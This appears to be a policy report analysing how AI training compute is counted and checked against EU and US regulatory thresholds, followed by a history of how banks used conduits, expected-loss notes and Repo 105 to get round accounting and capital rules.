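### Two ways to estimate

The hardware-based estimate is

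C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of a chip in FLOP/s, and U the utilisation, meaning the share of that peak the chips achieve. The European Commission applies it to one of its reference models, an image generator that trained for 200,000 hours of chip time on A100s. With a peak of 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s and 50% utilisation, the total is 200,000 × 3,600 × (3 × 10^14) × 0.5, or about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

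The architecture-based estimate uses the 6PD formula or a more detailed version of it. Another reference model has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, so the formula gives a total of 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12), or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

Utilisation is the weak point of the hardware method. The Commission assumed 50% for the image generator. At 40%, the total would be 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP, below the 10^23 threshold that the model helped to justify. For language models, Erben and colleagues give a normal range of 20% to 60%, because chips often sit idle until data arrives from memory or other calculations finish.

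Suppose the developer of the hypothetical model pre-trained it on 20,000 H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, the run's 6 × 10^25 FLOP would take about 87 days. An outsider who knew the number of chips and days, but knew only that utilisation was between 20% and 60%, would estimate a total between 3 × 10^25 and 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

"Utilisation" has several meanings. Model FLOP utilisation counts only the operations that the model's training requires, so it leaves out recomputed activations. A broader measure counts everything the chip calculates. Monitoring software often reports only the share of time that a chip was busy, which can be near 100% even when the chip is running far below its peak speed. The Commission's formula doesn't specify which measure to use, but since the Commission excludes recomputation, a provider should use model FLOP utilisation.

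Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation because it is simple, works for any training technique and reveals little about the model's design. But it can't separate activities that share the same chips, so a developer that wants to apply the Commission's exclusions will usually need the architecture method, which can assign operations to each activity.

Like the 6PD formula, the hardware estimate can be used before training starts, because the developer can measure utilisation in trial runs. Chip failures have little effect on such forecasts. During Llama 3's training, they occurred about every three hours but lowered utilisation by an estimated 1%. Compute for reinforcement learning is harder to forecast, since a developer can't know in advance how many rollouts a model will need before it stops improving.

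### Precision, integers and inactive parameters

Chips can represent numbers with 32, 16 or 8 bits, and each halving roughly doubles the number of operations per second. The Commission counts all floating-point operations the same at any precision. Erben and colleagues also recommend this, because models trained with the same FLOP at 32 and 16 bits perform almost equally well. Precision therefore doesn't change the architecture-based estimate, but it determines which peak speed belongs in the hardware formula. A developer that trained with 8 bits but used the 16-bit peak would report about half the true total.

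If a developer trains with 16 bits and generates rollouts with 8 bits on the same chips at the same time, it can't measure each process's utilisation separately. Erben and colleagues suggest using the 8-bit peak for both, which overstates the total.

Only the state laws mention integer operations, but whether they count could also matter near the EU threshold. The smaller model, with a tenth of the hypothetical model's computation, has a total of 1.1 × 10^25 on the Commission's wide measure. If its developer generated the rollouts in integer arithmetic, a literal reading would exclude those 2 × 10^24 operations, leaving 9 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold. The Commission could reply that Article 51(2) uses floating-point operations as a unit for measuring computation, and count each integer operation as one, which seems the better reading.

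Some experimental models store most weights in a single bit, which lets a chip replace multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues sensibly advise counting the operations the chip performs, but they also suggest that the 6 in the 6PD formula could fall to 0.16 for such models. They divided 6 by 38.3, the ratio between the energy used by 16-bit and 1-bit operations. With a factor of 0.16, the hypothetical model's pre-training would come to 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 6 × 10^25. A regulator shouldn't accept that factor, because an operation that uses less energy is still one operation, and replacing a multiplication and an addition with one addition would at most halve the count.

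For mixture-of-experts models, the main risk is using the wrong value for P. The Commission defines P as the total number of parameters, but it offers the formula only for dense models, which use every parameter on every token. If the hypothetical model had 2 trillion parameters, 500 billion of them active, a provider that overlooked this restriction and used the total for P would report 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP for pre-training, four times the correct figure.

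Another kind of sparse model sets half its parameters to zero in a regular pattern so that the chip can skip them. Erben and colleagues count only the operations on the other half. For this pattern, chip data sheets often list a doubled peak speed that includes the skipped multiplications, so a provider that used this figure would count operations the chip never performed.

### How far apart the estimates are

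Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models in Epoch AI's database. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They propose that developers report both estimates and that regulators compare the geometric mean with the threshold. If the higher estimate is 1.4 times the lower, the geometric mean is √1.4, or about 1.18, times the lower. Their annex recommends the harmonic mean instead, apparently by mistake, but at that ratio it is about 1.17 times the lower estimate, so the choice makes little difference.

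Averaging works well if the two estimates differ because of random error, but not if they measure different things. If the hypothetical developer recomputed every activation, a hardware estimate that included the repeated operations would give 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training, while the architecture estimate would still be 6 × 10^25. The geometric mean, 6.9 × 10^25, would include part of the recomputation, which the Commission excludes. It would be better to ask the developer to explain the difference.

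Erben and colleagues also derive their 20% allowance from this comparison, by rounding up the 18% gap between each estimate and the mean. They argue that a regulator can ignore minor techniques that together use less than this allowance. But an omission always lowers the total, whereas measurement error can also raise it. The 18% gap also applies only to an average pair of estimates. If two estimates differ by one standard deviation more than average, a factor of 2.08, each is 44% away from the geometric mean.

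The allowance could determine whether the hypothetical model crosses the threshold. Generating synthetic data accounts for 14% of its 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and generating rollouts for 18%, so leaving out either would put the total below 10^26.

The Commission adopted neither the averaging nor the allowance. It lets providers choose any method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A reported total between 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25 FLOP is therefore consistent with a true total on either side of the EU threshold. The Commission explains the margin by the difficulty of getting precise estimates, especially before training ends, so a provider whose best estimate is above the threshold should notify, even if a literal reading might let it report a total below the threshold. Under that reading, a provider that believes its total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP might report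 9 × 10^24, because 30% more than that is 1.17 × 10^25. The three state laws set no margin, so a dispute under them would be about the evidence for the actual total.

### The hypothetical model's totals

The table adds the hypothetical model's activities one at a time. The fourth column shows the smaller model's totals, which are one tenth as large. The last column compares the larger model's total with 10^26 and the smaller model's with 10^25, and the result is the same for both.

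| What counts | Total (FLOP) | Range with a 30% error | Smaller model (FLOP) | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 6.0 × 10^25 | 4.2 to 7.8 × 10^25 | 6.0 × 10^24 | No |
| Also post-training updates | 7.5 × 10^25 | 5.3 to 9.8 × 10^25 | 7.5 × 10^24 | No |
| Also rollouts | 9.5 × 10^25 | 6.7 to 12.4 × 10^25 | 9.5 × 10^24 | No, but an error could change this |
| Also kept synthetic samples | 9.65 × 10^25 | 6.8 to 12.5 × 10^25 | 9.65 × 10^24 | No, but an error could change this |
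| Also discarded synthetic samples | 1.1 × 10^26 | 0.77 to 1.43 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes, but an error could change this |
| Also the teacher's training | 4.1 × 10^26 | 2.9 to 5.3 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^25 | Yes |

Each model exceeds its threshold only if the total includes the compute used to generate the discarded synthetic samples. That compute counts under the Commission's wide measure but probably not under the three state laws, so the larger model probably falls just under their threshold of 10^26.

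Errors much smaller than 30% can change these answers. The total with rollouts is 5% below the threshold, and the total with all synthetic samples would drop below it if reduced by 9%. For Llama 3.1 405B, the detailed calculation gave 1.07 times the result of the simple formula. If the same ratio applied to the hypothetical model, the total with rollouts would be about 1.01 × 10^26. Even if a developer used the right counting rule, relying on 6PD would then lead it to conclude wrongly that the model was below the American threshold.

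### What an outsider can check

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document the computation they used, the training time and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission can demand this documentation under Article 91 and, if it is insufficient, evaluate the model under Article 92. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

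A regulator can start by comparing the hardware and architecture estimates. Erben and colleagues would treat a more than tenfold difference as evidence of non-compliance. This test might expose a crude false report, but the hypothetical model's totals with pre-training only and with all synthetic samples differ by a factor of only 1.8. Erben and colleagues concede that the comparison can't detect fraud, because both sets of figures come from the provider.

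The two estimates may not even be independent. A developer calculates model FLOP utilisation from the number of tokens it processes per second:

U = (6 × P × tokens per second) / (N × H).

Putting this utilisation figure into the hardware formula gives C = 6 × P × (tokens per second) × L, which equals 6PD because tokens per second × L is D. The two estimates will therefore agree even if the developer reported the wrong number of parameters. To check the total independently, the regulator needs a utilisation figure from another source, such as measurements on similar chips.

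Cloud companies can provide evidence that the developer doesn't control. For billing, they record how many chips a customer used, for how long and how the chips were connected. Tens of thousands of chips on a fast network suggest a large training run, and traffic between them can narrow the estimate. These records mostly give an upper limit on training compute, because a customer may use the same chips for other work. They can also miss some compute, because a developer can split its work among several cloud companies or own its data centres. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and it is unclear whether the AI Act gives legal authority to demand their records, so Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could voluntarily request them as proof of compliance.

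A regulator could also estimate chip time from energy use. If each of the 20,000 chips draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, 87 days of pre-training take about 58 gigawatt-hours. The regulator could work back from this to 42 million chip-hours. Without knowing the utilisation, it could again only place the total between 3 × 10^25 and 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

Benchmark scores can show that a model performs unusually well for its reported compute. They can't distinguish between the rows of the table, because every row describes the same model with the same scores. They also aren't precise enough to separate models trained with similar amounts of compute. With the exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues found, increasing training compute from 9.5 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP would lower loss by only 0.7%. A high score is a reason to ask questions but not evidence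 of a false report, because it may also come from a good teacher model or better data.

To find runs that a developer never declared, regulators could require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, as banks must under money-laundering rules, or they could keep a register of large computing clusters. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report clusters with a peak above 10^20 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size reaches 10^25 FLOP in three days and 10^26 in 29. Researchers have also proposed chips that log their own activity, but these aren't available yet.

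### Records and labels

An outsider can recognise some activities from the evidence they leave. For others, the evidence shows only that chips were running, so whether the operations count depends on the developer's description.

| Activity | Possible evidence | What depends on the developer's description |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | A long job on many connected chips; parameter and token counts | Whether part of it was an abandoned branch |
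| Updates in reinforcement learning | Training logs and saved checkpoints | Very little |
| Reused weights | Files and documentation of the earlier model | Very little, if the regulator can compare the weights |
| Rollouts | Chip time used to generate text | Whether the text was for training, evaluation or customers |
| Kept synthetic data | The stored dataset | Which model wrote it, and for which project |
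| Discarded synthetic data | Chip time, and the text if the developer kept it | Whether it was a rejected sample or a failed experiment |

Pre-training and updates, which leave the clearest records, account for 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP of the hypothetical model's total. Generating text accounts for the other 3.5 × 10^25, which takes the total past 10^26. Erben and colleagues note that developers can spread generation across smaller sites more easily than training, so it is also harder to recognise from outside. A regulator would therefore find generation the hardest part of the total to check.

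Employees can help a regulator check a total, because an engineer usually knows whether a batch of text was an experiment. The Commission has launched a whistleblower tool and a separate channel for companies that build on others' models, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press report, adds that the Commission reserves the right to interview company staff and is adding 38 people to the AI Office. A regulator could also require developers to record the purpose of each generation job when it starts, which would make it harder to reclassify rejected samples as failed experiments once the total neared a threshold.

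### What developers have disclosed

Developers seldom report training compute, and those that do often don't explain how they estimated it. Meta's paper on Llama 3.1 405B is one of the better sources. Erben and colleagues use it as a model for the documentation a provider should send with a notification, although it lacks complete information about the training data. DeepSeek's figures for R1 cover more stages but are in chip-hours, and Cursor gives only relative figures, as shares and multiples.

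Totals that providers report to the Commission don't automatically become public. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but a list of names wouldn't show how each provider counted. The text of Article 52 in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* also allows the Commission to designate models without a notification, so the list could include those models too. In the United States, SB 53 doesn't require developers to disclose their totals.

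The AI Office made its first formal requests for information in August 2026, on 24 August according to Mätzler and 29 August according to Mondaq. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data. Neither description mentions how providers had counted their compute.

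The Commission hasn't named the recipients of the requests. In October it was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which adds that the requests don't imply wrongdoing. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, reports that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties. The AI Office must therefore have had a working list of these providers by August, but it could have compiled that list from notifications, public estimates or its own assessments.

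## How accounting and capital rules decided what a bank holds

Accountants and bank regulators have to decide which assets belong to a bank, just as a compute regulator has to decide which operations belong to a model. This is hardest when a bank moves loans to a separate entity but promises to support that entity. Accounting rules determine whether the loans stay in the bank's published accounts. Capital rules determine how much of the bank's own money has to back the loans, and regulators don't have to follow the accounts when they set that amount. Before the 2007–2009 financial crisis, banks found ways to avoid both sets of rules.

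### Balance sheets, capital and conduits

A bank's balance sheet lists what it owns, mostly loans and securities, and what it owes, mostly deposits and other borrowing. The difference is the bank's equity, which belongs to its shareholders and absorbs losses first. A capital requirement sets a minimum for equity and similar funds relative to assets. The 1988 accord of the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, set this minimum at 8% of risk-weighted assets. Ordinary company loans were weighted at 100%, and safer assets at less. US banks also had to meet a leverage ratio, which compares capital with total unweighted assets.

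Conduits let banks satisfy these rules with less capital. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) describes how most conduits bought assets that took three to five years to mature and paid for them with commercial paper, short-term debt that fell due within 30 days. When that debt fell due, the conduit sold new commercial paper to repay it. If investors stopped buying, the conduit couldn't repay them without help, so the sponsoring bank almost always provided a guarantee.

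Suppose a bank has $100 billion of company loans, $92 billion of deposits and $8 billion of equity, exactly the required 8%. It sells $40 billion of the loans to a conduit at face value and uses the cash to repay deposits. It also promises to buy the loans back at face value if the conduit can't sell new paper. The bank now has $60 billion of loans, $52 billion of deposits and the same $8 billion of equity. The capital it needs depends on how the regulator treats the promise:

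| Share of the $40 billion promise that counts as a loan | Required capital | Spare capital |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $8 billion | None |
| 10% | $5.12 billion | $2.88 billion |
| 0% | $4.8 billion | $3.2 billion |

In the last row, the bank can make another $40 billion of loans without raising equity. Its reported capital ratio is then 8% again, but it bears the risk on $140 billion of loans. Losing 5.7% of that total would wipe out its equity, compared with 8% before.

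### Outside equity and passive entities

Until 2003, a US company could generally leave a special-purpose entity out of its accounts if outside investors controlled the entity, took the first losses, and had put in equity worth at least 3% of the entity's assets. For the $40 billion conduit, the minimum would have been $1.2 billion.

The 3% was an accounting convention unrelated to how risky the assets were, and it ignored what the sponsor could lose on the other 97%. A sponsor that guaranteed all of the conduit's debt could still have kept the conduit off its balance sheet, even though an outsider with $1.2 billion at stake would have absorbed only the first 3% of losses.

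A second exemption came from Statement 140 (FAS 140) of the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets US accounting rules. The exemption covered qualifying special-purpose entities, which had to be passive, holding a set of assets on terms fixed in advance. A seller could leave such an entity out of its accounts even if the seller kept all of the riskiest class of securities. For example, a bank could sell $1 billion of mortgages to a qualifying entity, keep the $50 million class that took the first losses, and report only that $50 million. If the mortgages lost 4%, or $40 million, the bank would bear the whole loss.

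Most conduits didn't qualify because they kept buying new assets. GlobalCapital's *Consolidation Of Special Purpose Entities* describes the two resulting sets of rules, one for actively managed entities such as conduits and another for passive pools of mortgages and similar assets.

The collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001 discredited the first set of rules. Enron had used entities similar to conduits to hide how much it had borrowed. FASB began a review, and its first draft was much stricter than the old 3% threshold for outside equity. According to IAS Plus, an accounting news site, the draft would have required a sponsor to justify the amount of outside equity even if it was 10% of assets or more.

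### FIN 46(R) and the expected-loss test

In January 2003, FASB issued Interpretation 46, and in December it issued a revised version known as FIN 46(R). The interpretation introduced the term "variable interest entity" for an entity that has too little equity to finance itself without extra support, or whose shareholders lack an owner's usual powers, exposure to losses or right to profits. The entity's "primary beneficiary" had to include the entity's assets in its own accounts. The primary beneficiary was whoever would absorb a majority of the entity's expected losses, receive a majority of its expected leftover returns, or both. Slides by a FASB board member, published by the IFRS Foundation, describe absorbing losses as the most important condition.

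This improved on the 3% convention because it depended on who would lose money, but sponsors quickly found two weaknesses. First, if nobody had a majority, nobody had to consolidate, as an accountant explains in Project Finance's *New Rules For Off-Balance-Sheet Financing*. Second, "expected" losses are an average, so a small loss that happens almost every year can outweigh an enormous one that almost never happens.

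Suppose the $40 billion conduit loses $30 million in 99 years out of 100 and $2.03 billion in the other year. Multiplying each loss by its probability, which simplifies the standard's own calculation, gives an expected loss of

0.99 × $30 million + 0.01 × $2,030 million = $50 million a year.

The bank sells an outside investor a note that absorbs the first $30 million of losses each year. The investor bears $30 million of the $50 million, or 60%, and becomes the primary beneficiary, so the bank can leave the conduit out of its accounts. But in the bad year, the investor loses $30 million and the bank loses $2 billion.

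The result also depends on the probability of the bad year, which nobody can measure well because a decade of good years can't show which estimate is right. If the bad year comes twice in a century, the expected loss is $70 million, the investor's share drops to 43%, and the bank has to consolidate.

Bankers called these instruments expected-loss notes. GlobalCapital's *Expected Loss Notes Could Solve CDO Consolidation Puzzle* reports that the plan was to sell them to hedge funds, so that the funds, rather than the bank, would have to consolidate the deal. Acharya and colleagues cite an industry estimate that the notes made up about 0.1% of conduit assets, or $40 million for a conduit of this size.

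Most banks chose to restructure their conduits, for several reasons. CFO magazine reported that Wachovia expected consolidation to reduce its net interest margin by about 0.05 percentage points. A managing director at JP Morgan worried that having a conduit on the balance sheet would limit the bank's future business. Of the three restructuring methods banks considered, only the expected-loss note proved workable.

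One commentator in Asset Securitization Report's *Market leader Citigroup to set expected loss precedent* disputed the method, arguing that a sponsor that took losses before the note's investor might have to consolidate the conduit. Defenders replied that the conduit's risk to its sponsor was too small to justify putting the whole conduit on the sponsor's balance sheet. This would have been a fair argument for counting part of the conduit, but accounting rules only let sponsors count all of it or none.

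The banks' filings show how well the notes kept conduit assets off their balance sheets. Citigroup restructured two large conduits and had less than $1 billion of conduit assets left on its balance sheet. Acharya and colleagues put its conduits at $93 billion in early 2007, slightly more than its core capital. Bank of America used the notes to remove $8 billion from its balance sheet in October 2003, and a year later it had $45.4 billion in unconsolidated conduits and $7.7 billion in consolidated ones. Another study they cite identified 13 banks that had reported restructuring conduits to avoid consolidation. Asset Securitization Report's *Innovation Awards*, which celebrated the "FIN 46 solution", said the new interpretation had so far been more symbolic than practical.

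The first version of the test also made companies consolidate assets on which they could lose very little. Asset Securitization Report's *FASB no relief in sight for CDO managers* reports that the fund manager BlackRock expected to consolidate $2.6 billion of assets that it managed for others, mainly because of its fees, although it could lose at most $14.3 million. Federated Investors expected to consolidate $1.1 billion and could lose less than $1 million. The December revision dropped the bias against decision-makers that had produced such results. Within the same year, the test had also proved too narrow, because it missed banks that bore most of the risk.

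### The capital rule for conduits

Bank regulators normally start from a bank's accounts when they calculate its capital requirement, so a bank that consolidated a conduit would have needed more capital. In October 2003, four US agencies prevented this by temporarily allowing banks to exclude consolidated conduit assets from risk-weighted assets. *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2004), a rule the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued with the other three agencies, made the exclusion permanent.

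They argued that a sponsor should hold capital against the guarantees it gave and not against the conduit's assets, because its risk was usually confined to those guarantees. The argument makes sense if the guarantees cover only part of the assets. But the rule's worked example includes bank commitments that cover 100% of the assets in each pool.

The rule also changed the charge for these commitments. A credit guarantee, which covers losses on the assets, already counted in full. A liquidity facility, which in principle covers only delays in getting cash, counted at 50% if it ran for more than a year and at 0% otherwise, so sponsors could avoid the charge by limiting the term to a year.

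The agencies recognised that this was wrong, because a bank might have to buy assets from a conduit at the first sign of trouble and so bear credit risk however short the commitment. They proposed a factor of 20% for short commitments. Of the 13 comment letters, seven called 20% too high, and six of those suggested 5% to 10%. The agencies settled on 10%, citing banks' record of low losses and the agencies' own examinations of how much capital banks set aside internally, both of which came from years without a crisis.

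With the 10% factor, a bank needed $320 million of capital for the $40 billion conduit, compared with $3.2 billion for the same loans on its balance sheet. If the conduit held top-rated securities with a 20% risk weight, the figures were $64 million and $640 million. A bank that also guaranteed the first 10% of losses had to count that part in full. For company loans, it needed 8% × ($4 billion + 10% × $36 billion) = $608 million, still less than a fifth of the $3.2 billion.

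The agencies added a quality test. From September 2005, a facility got the low factor only if the bank couldn't use it to buy assets that were 90 days or more overdue, or to buy rated assets that had fallen below investment grade. The agencies had proposed a 60-day limit, but banks objected that this was too strict for credit cards and mortgages.

Expected-loss notes remained useful after this rule because the exclusion didn't apply to the leverage ratio, for which a bank still had to include a consolidated conduit in its total assets. A bank therefore needed non-consolidation to satisfy the leverage ratio and the capital rule's exclusion to satisfy the risk-weighted ratio, and US banks could get both.

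European banks were in a similar position. International accounting standards required them to consolidate their conduits, but most European regulators kept calculating capital as if the conduits were separate. Spain and Portugal required the same capital for conduit assets as for assets on the balance sheet, and banks in those countries didn't sponsor conduits. Two countries are a small sample, but this is what one would expect if banks sponsored conduits mainly to reduce their capital requirements.

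### Who bore the losses

Acharya and colleagues tested whether conduits moved risk to outside investors or only reduced the capital held against it. They collected reports from 2001 to 2009 by the rating agency Moody's on 938 conduits, which they believe were practically all of them. They combined these reports with banks' financial accounts, share prices and records of 777,758 sales of commercial paper in the United States. At the start of 2007, 301 conduits had $1.24 trillion of commercial paper outstanding, and commercial banks sponsored about three quarters of it.

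They ranked the sponsors' guarantees from strongest to weakest and traced what happened to investors who held the paper when the crisis began:

| Guarantee | What the sponsor promised | Share of paper, January 2007 | Share that had defaulted by December 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | To repay maturing paper whatever the assets were worth | 13% | 0% |
| Liquidity | To repay it unless the assets were in default | 61% | 0% |
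| Extendible notes | The same, but the conduit could delay repayment, usually by up to 60 days | 19% | 7.4% |
| Structured investment vehicle | Similar support for the paper, but the entity also had longer-term debt without a guarantee | 7% | 16.6% |

A liquidity guarantee formally left investors with the risk of default, but sponsors defined default by measures that change slowly, such as a credit rating or the share of late payments. Half of the outstanding paper was due within 28 days, so worried investors could wait for repayment before the assets were officially in default. The bank then held the assets and took the loss, yet regulators treated its guarantee as covering almost none of that risk.

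The crisis in this market started on 9 August 2007, when the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities. Outstanding paper fell from $1.3 trillion in July to $833 billion in December. The amount outstanding at conduits with the two weaker guarantees fell by about half relative to conduits with liquidity guarantees. Conduits with liquidity guarantees and those with credit guarantees did not differ significantly, so investors seem to have regarded the two guarantees as equally good, although only one of them required full capital.

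Investors got all their money back on 97.5% of the paper. Acharya and colleagues had no data on what the assets lost, so they assumed loss rates of 5% and 15%. At those rates, sponsors would have lost $68 billion or $204 billion, and outside investors about $2 billion or $5 billion. The totals are rough, but the split between sponsors and investors is much more reliable because it follows from the repayment records. The method may overstate investors' losses, since it counts a conduit as defaulting whenever no announcement confirmed full repayment.

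Share prices also support this. Over the three days around 9 August, shares in a bank whose conduits were as large as its equity returned about 1.1 percentage points less than shares in a bank with no conduits. In the preceding seven months, returns were not related to conduit size.

The evidence that banks set up conduits to save capital is good but less direct. Among 126 large American and European banks, those with less equity relative to total assets sponsored more paper with liquidity guarantees. Equity relative to risk-weighted assets was not significantly related to this sponsorship, as one would expect if banks were using conduits to keep that ratio up. Equity was also unrelated to sponsorship of paper with credit guarantees, which gave investors almost the same protection but saved no capital. This last comparison is the most convincing part of the study, because weaker banks that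 simply wanted more investments or fees should have used both kinds of guarantee.

The timing also fits, though it is weaker evidence. Growth stalled in 2001 when FASB started its review and resumed in late 2004 once regulators had made the exclusion permanent. But mortgage lending was also booming, and the 2004 rule raised the charge on short commitments from 0% to 10%. Growth seems to have resumed because banks no longer had to fear a full charge.

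If equity costs five percentage points more than debt, a full capital charge of 8% equity would cost a bank 8% × 5% = 0.4% of a conduit's assets a year. The few banks that reported conduit revenue separately earned about 0.1%. The charge would have turned that profit into a loss of 0.3%, so Acharya and colleagues conclude that it would probably have discouraged banks from setting up conduits.

Capital equal to 8% of conduit assets wouldn't have covered every possible loss. For the 30 largest bank sponsors, it came to $69 billion, or an average of 6.1% of their core capital. The share was 8.2% at Citigroup and 79.9% at the German bank Sachsen Landesbank. Sachsen couldn't honour its guarantees and needed a bailout on 17 August 2007, eight days after the run began.

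### Rescues without a contract

Structured investment vehicles, or SIVs, resembled conduits but also sold longer-term debt that no bank guaranteed, about $400 billion of it by July 2007. Investors in the riskiest class were supposed to take the first losses.

In November 2007, HSBC announced it would take two SIVs with about $45 billion of assets onto its balance sheet. Citigroup did the same in December with about $49 billion. Neither bank was contractually obliged to rescue all of its SIVs' lenders. They acted largely to protect their reputations and to avoid a forced sale of the assets, which would have lowered the value of similar securities elsewhere.

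FIN 46(R) had no way to account for these rescues in advance. Before them, the riskiest class of investors could plausibly bear most of the expected losses, so the bank had no reason to consolidate. Once Citigroup promised support, it bore most of those losses and consolidated the SIVs, but by then the losses were already on their way. Regulators had seen the guarantees to conduits and required too little capital against them, whereas much of the support that mattered for SIVs was unwritten.

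### Lehman's Repo 105

The investment bank Lehman Brothers used repurchase agreements, or repos, to reduce its reported assets without any special-purpose entity. In a repo, a firm sells securities and agrees to buy them back a few days later at a slightly higher price. This is effectively a loan with the securities as collateral, so they normally stay on the borrower's balance sheet.

FAS 140 allowed a firm to record a sale if it had given up effective control of the securities. One condition for keeping control was having enough cash to replace them if the other party failed to return them. Lehman handed over securities worth at least $105 for every $100 of cash it received, more than in an ordinary repo, and argued that $100 wasn't enough to replace them. It then recorded the deal as a sale, used the cash to pay off other debts just before the quarter ended, and bought the securities back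 a few days into the next quarter.

Anton Valukas, the examiner in Lehman's bankruptcy, reported in 2010 that these deals had removed about $50 billion from the balance sheet at the end of the second quarter of 2008. Lehman's reported ratio of net assets to equity was 12.1, and without the deals it would have been 13.9. For example, a firm with $350 billion of assets and $25 billion of equity has a ratio of 14. If it uses $50 billion of such deals to repay debt, its ratio is 12 on the day it reports and 14 again a week later.

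Lehman posted extra collateral to cross the accounting threshold used to judge who controlled the securities. This made the deal more expensive for Lehman but did not change who bore the risk on the securities.

### Power and significant exposure

By 2008, legislators were comparing the banks with Enron, and one speaker at a U.S. Senate hearing said the country was facing a similar problem again only six years later. FASB proposed new rules that year and completed them in June 2009 as Statements 166 and 167, which took effect in 2010.

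Statement 166 abolished the qualifying special-purpose entity. FASB also proposed deleting the related exemptions from FIN 46(R), which would subject former qualifying entities to the same consolidation test as others (IAS Plus, 2008). According to Mondaq (2009), these entities included most trusts that held car loans and credit card debt, as well as mortgage pools without government backing.

Statement 167 replaced the expected-loss majority with a test in two parts, which FASB (2015) repeats in a later amendment. A company consolidates a variable interest entity if it has both

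- the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance, and
- an obligation to absorb losses, or a right to receive benefits, that "could potentially be significant" to the entity.

Under this test, the expected-loss note no longer helps the bank avoid consolidating the conduit. In the $40 billion example, the investor bears 60% of expected losses but makes no decisions about the conduit. The bank chooses the assets and could lose $2 billion, which is clearly significant even if it happens once in a century. Because the test covers "potentially" significant losses, the bank can't avoid consolidation by arguing that the bad year is unlikely. The test requires more judgement than before, because FASB set no percentage for "significant" and people can disagree about which activities matter most.

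The new test was also too broad at first. It would have made many asset managers consolidate the funds they run, and most people who prepare or read accounts thought such consolidation would be useless (PwC, 2014). FASB postponed the test for these funds and left them under the old approach based on risks and rewards.

The International Accounting Standards Board adopted a similar test in IFRS 10, which it issued in 2011 for use from 2013. Under IFRS 10, an investor controls an entity if the investor has power over the entity, is exposed to returns that vary with the entity's performance, and can use that power to affect those returns. Unlike the American rules, IFRS 10 applies one test to every kind of entity, including ordinary companies with voting shares.

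The third condition distinguishes a company that acts for itself from an agent acting for others. A manager that earns a normal 1% fee, has no money in the fund and can be removed at the investors' request is probably an agent and doesn't consolidate the fund. If the same manager owns a large share of the fund and investors can't easily remove it, it probably consolidates the fund. IFRS 10 sets no fixed ownership share at which a manager stops being an agent, so a manager can't avoid consolidation just by staying slightly below a threshold.

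In January 2010 US regulators also changed the capital rules, withdrawing the exclusion for consolidated conduits and letting banks phase in the effect over that year. Newly consolidated assets then counted in both capital ratios, and the choice of accounting test began to affect how much capital banks needed.

In a 2018 paper, Yiwei Dou, Stephen Ryan and Biqin Xie found that banks that had to consolidate securitisation entities approved a smaller share of mortgage applications than other banks and sold more of the mortgages they made. This suggests that the rule change affected lending as well as reporting. It is harder to say how much of the effect came from accounting, because the capital treatment changed at the same time and the banks with the most securitised assets were also recovering from the crisis.

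### Step-in risk

Even a good control test can miss support that a bank hasn't promised. The Basel Committee's *Identification and management of step-in risk* (2017) addresses this gap. Step-in risk is the risk that a bank will support a struggling entity outside its regulatory accounts when no contract requires it to, or will give more support than a contract requires. Banks usually do this because they fear for their reputation. The Committee's *Step-in risk* (2026) restates the 2017 guidelines as part of a consolidated set.

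A bank starts by listing the unconsolidated entities that it sponsors, invests in or is otherwise involved with. It can leave out those too small to matter, but it has to judge similar entities together, because a rescue of one may lead investors to expect a rescue of the rest. It also leaves out entities that the law clearly forbids it to support. A contractual ban isn't enough.

The bank then assesses the remaining entities against 11 indicators. Some concern the bank's formal role, such as the guarantees it gives and its influence over decisions, even when that influence falls short of accounting control. Others concern what people expect of the bank. For example, investors may be counting on a rescue if they accept a lower return than the entity's assets would justify, or if the entity's link to the bank improves its credit rating. The Committee also lists a shared brand name, long-term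 assets financed with short-term debt, and earlier rescues of similar entities. HSBC's and Citigroup's SIVs would have matched several of these indicators before their rescue.

The bank chooses its response, with no automatic capital charge, and reports its assessment to its supervisor, who can challenge it. The strongest response is to consolidate the entity for regulatory purposes. The Committee sees a strong case for this if the entity seems designed to avoid consolidation, if the bank takes on most of its risks or benefits, or if investors expect substantial support. But it expects such cases to be rare.

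If consolidating the whole entity would be excessive, the bank or supervisor can count part of it. For example, a bank might already hold capital against a $10 billion commitment to an entity with $40 billion of assets. Applying a 20% conversion factor to the remaining $30 billion gives $6 billion, which at a risk weight of 100% requires another $480 million of capital. The Committee doesn't prescribe the factor because the likely support varies widely between entities.

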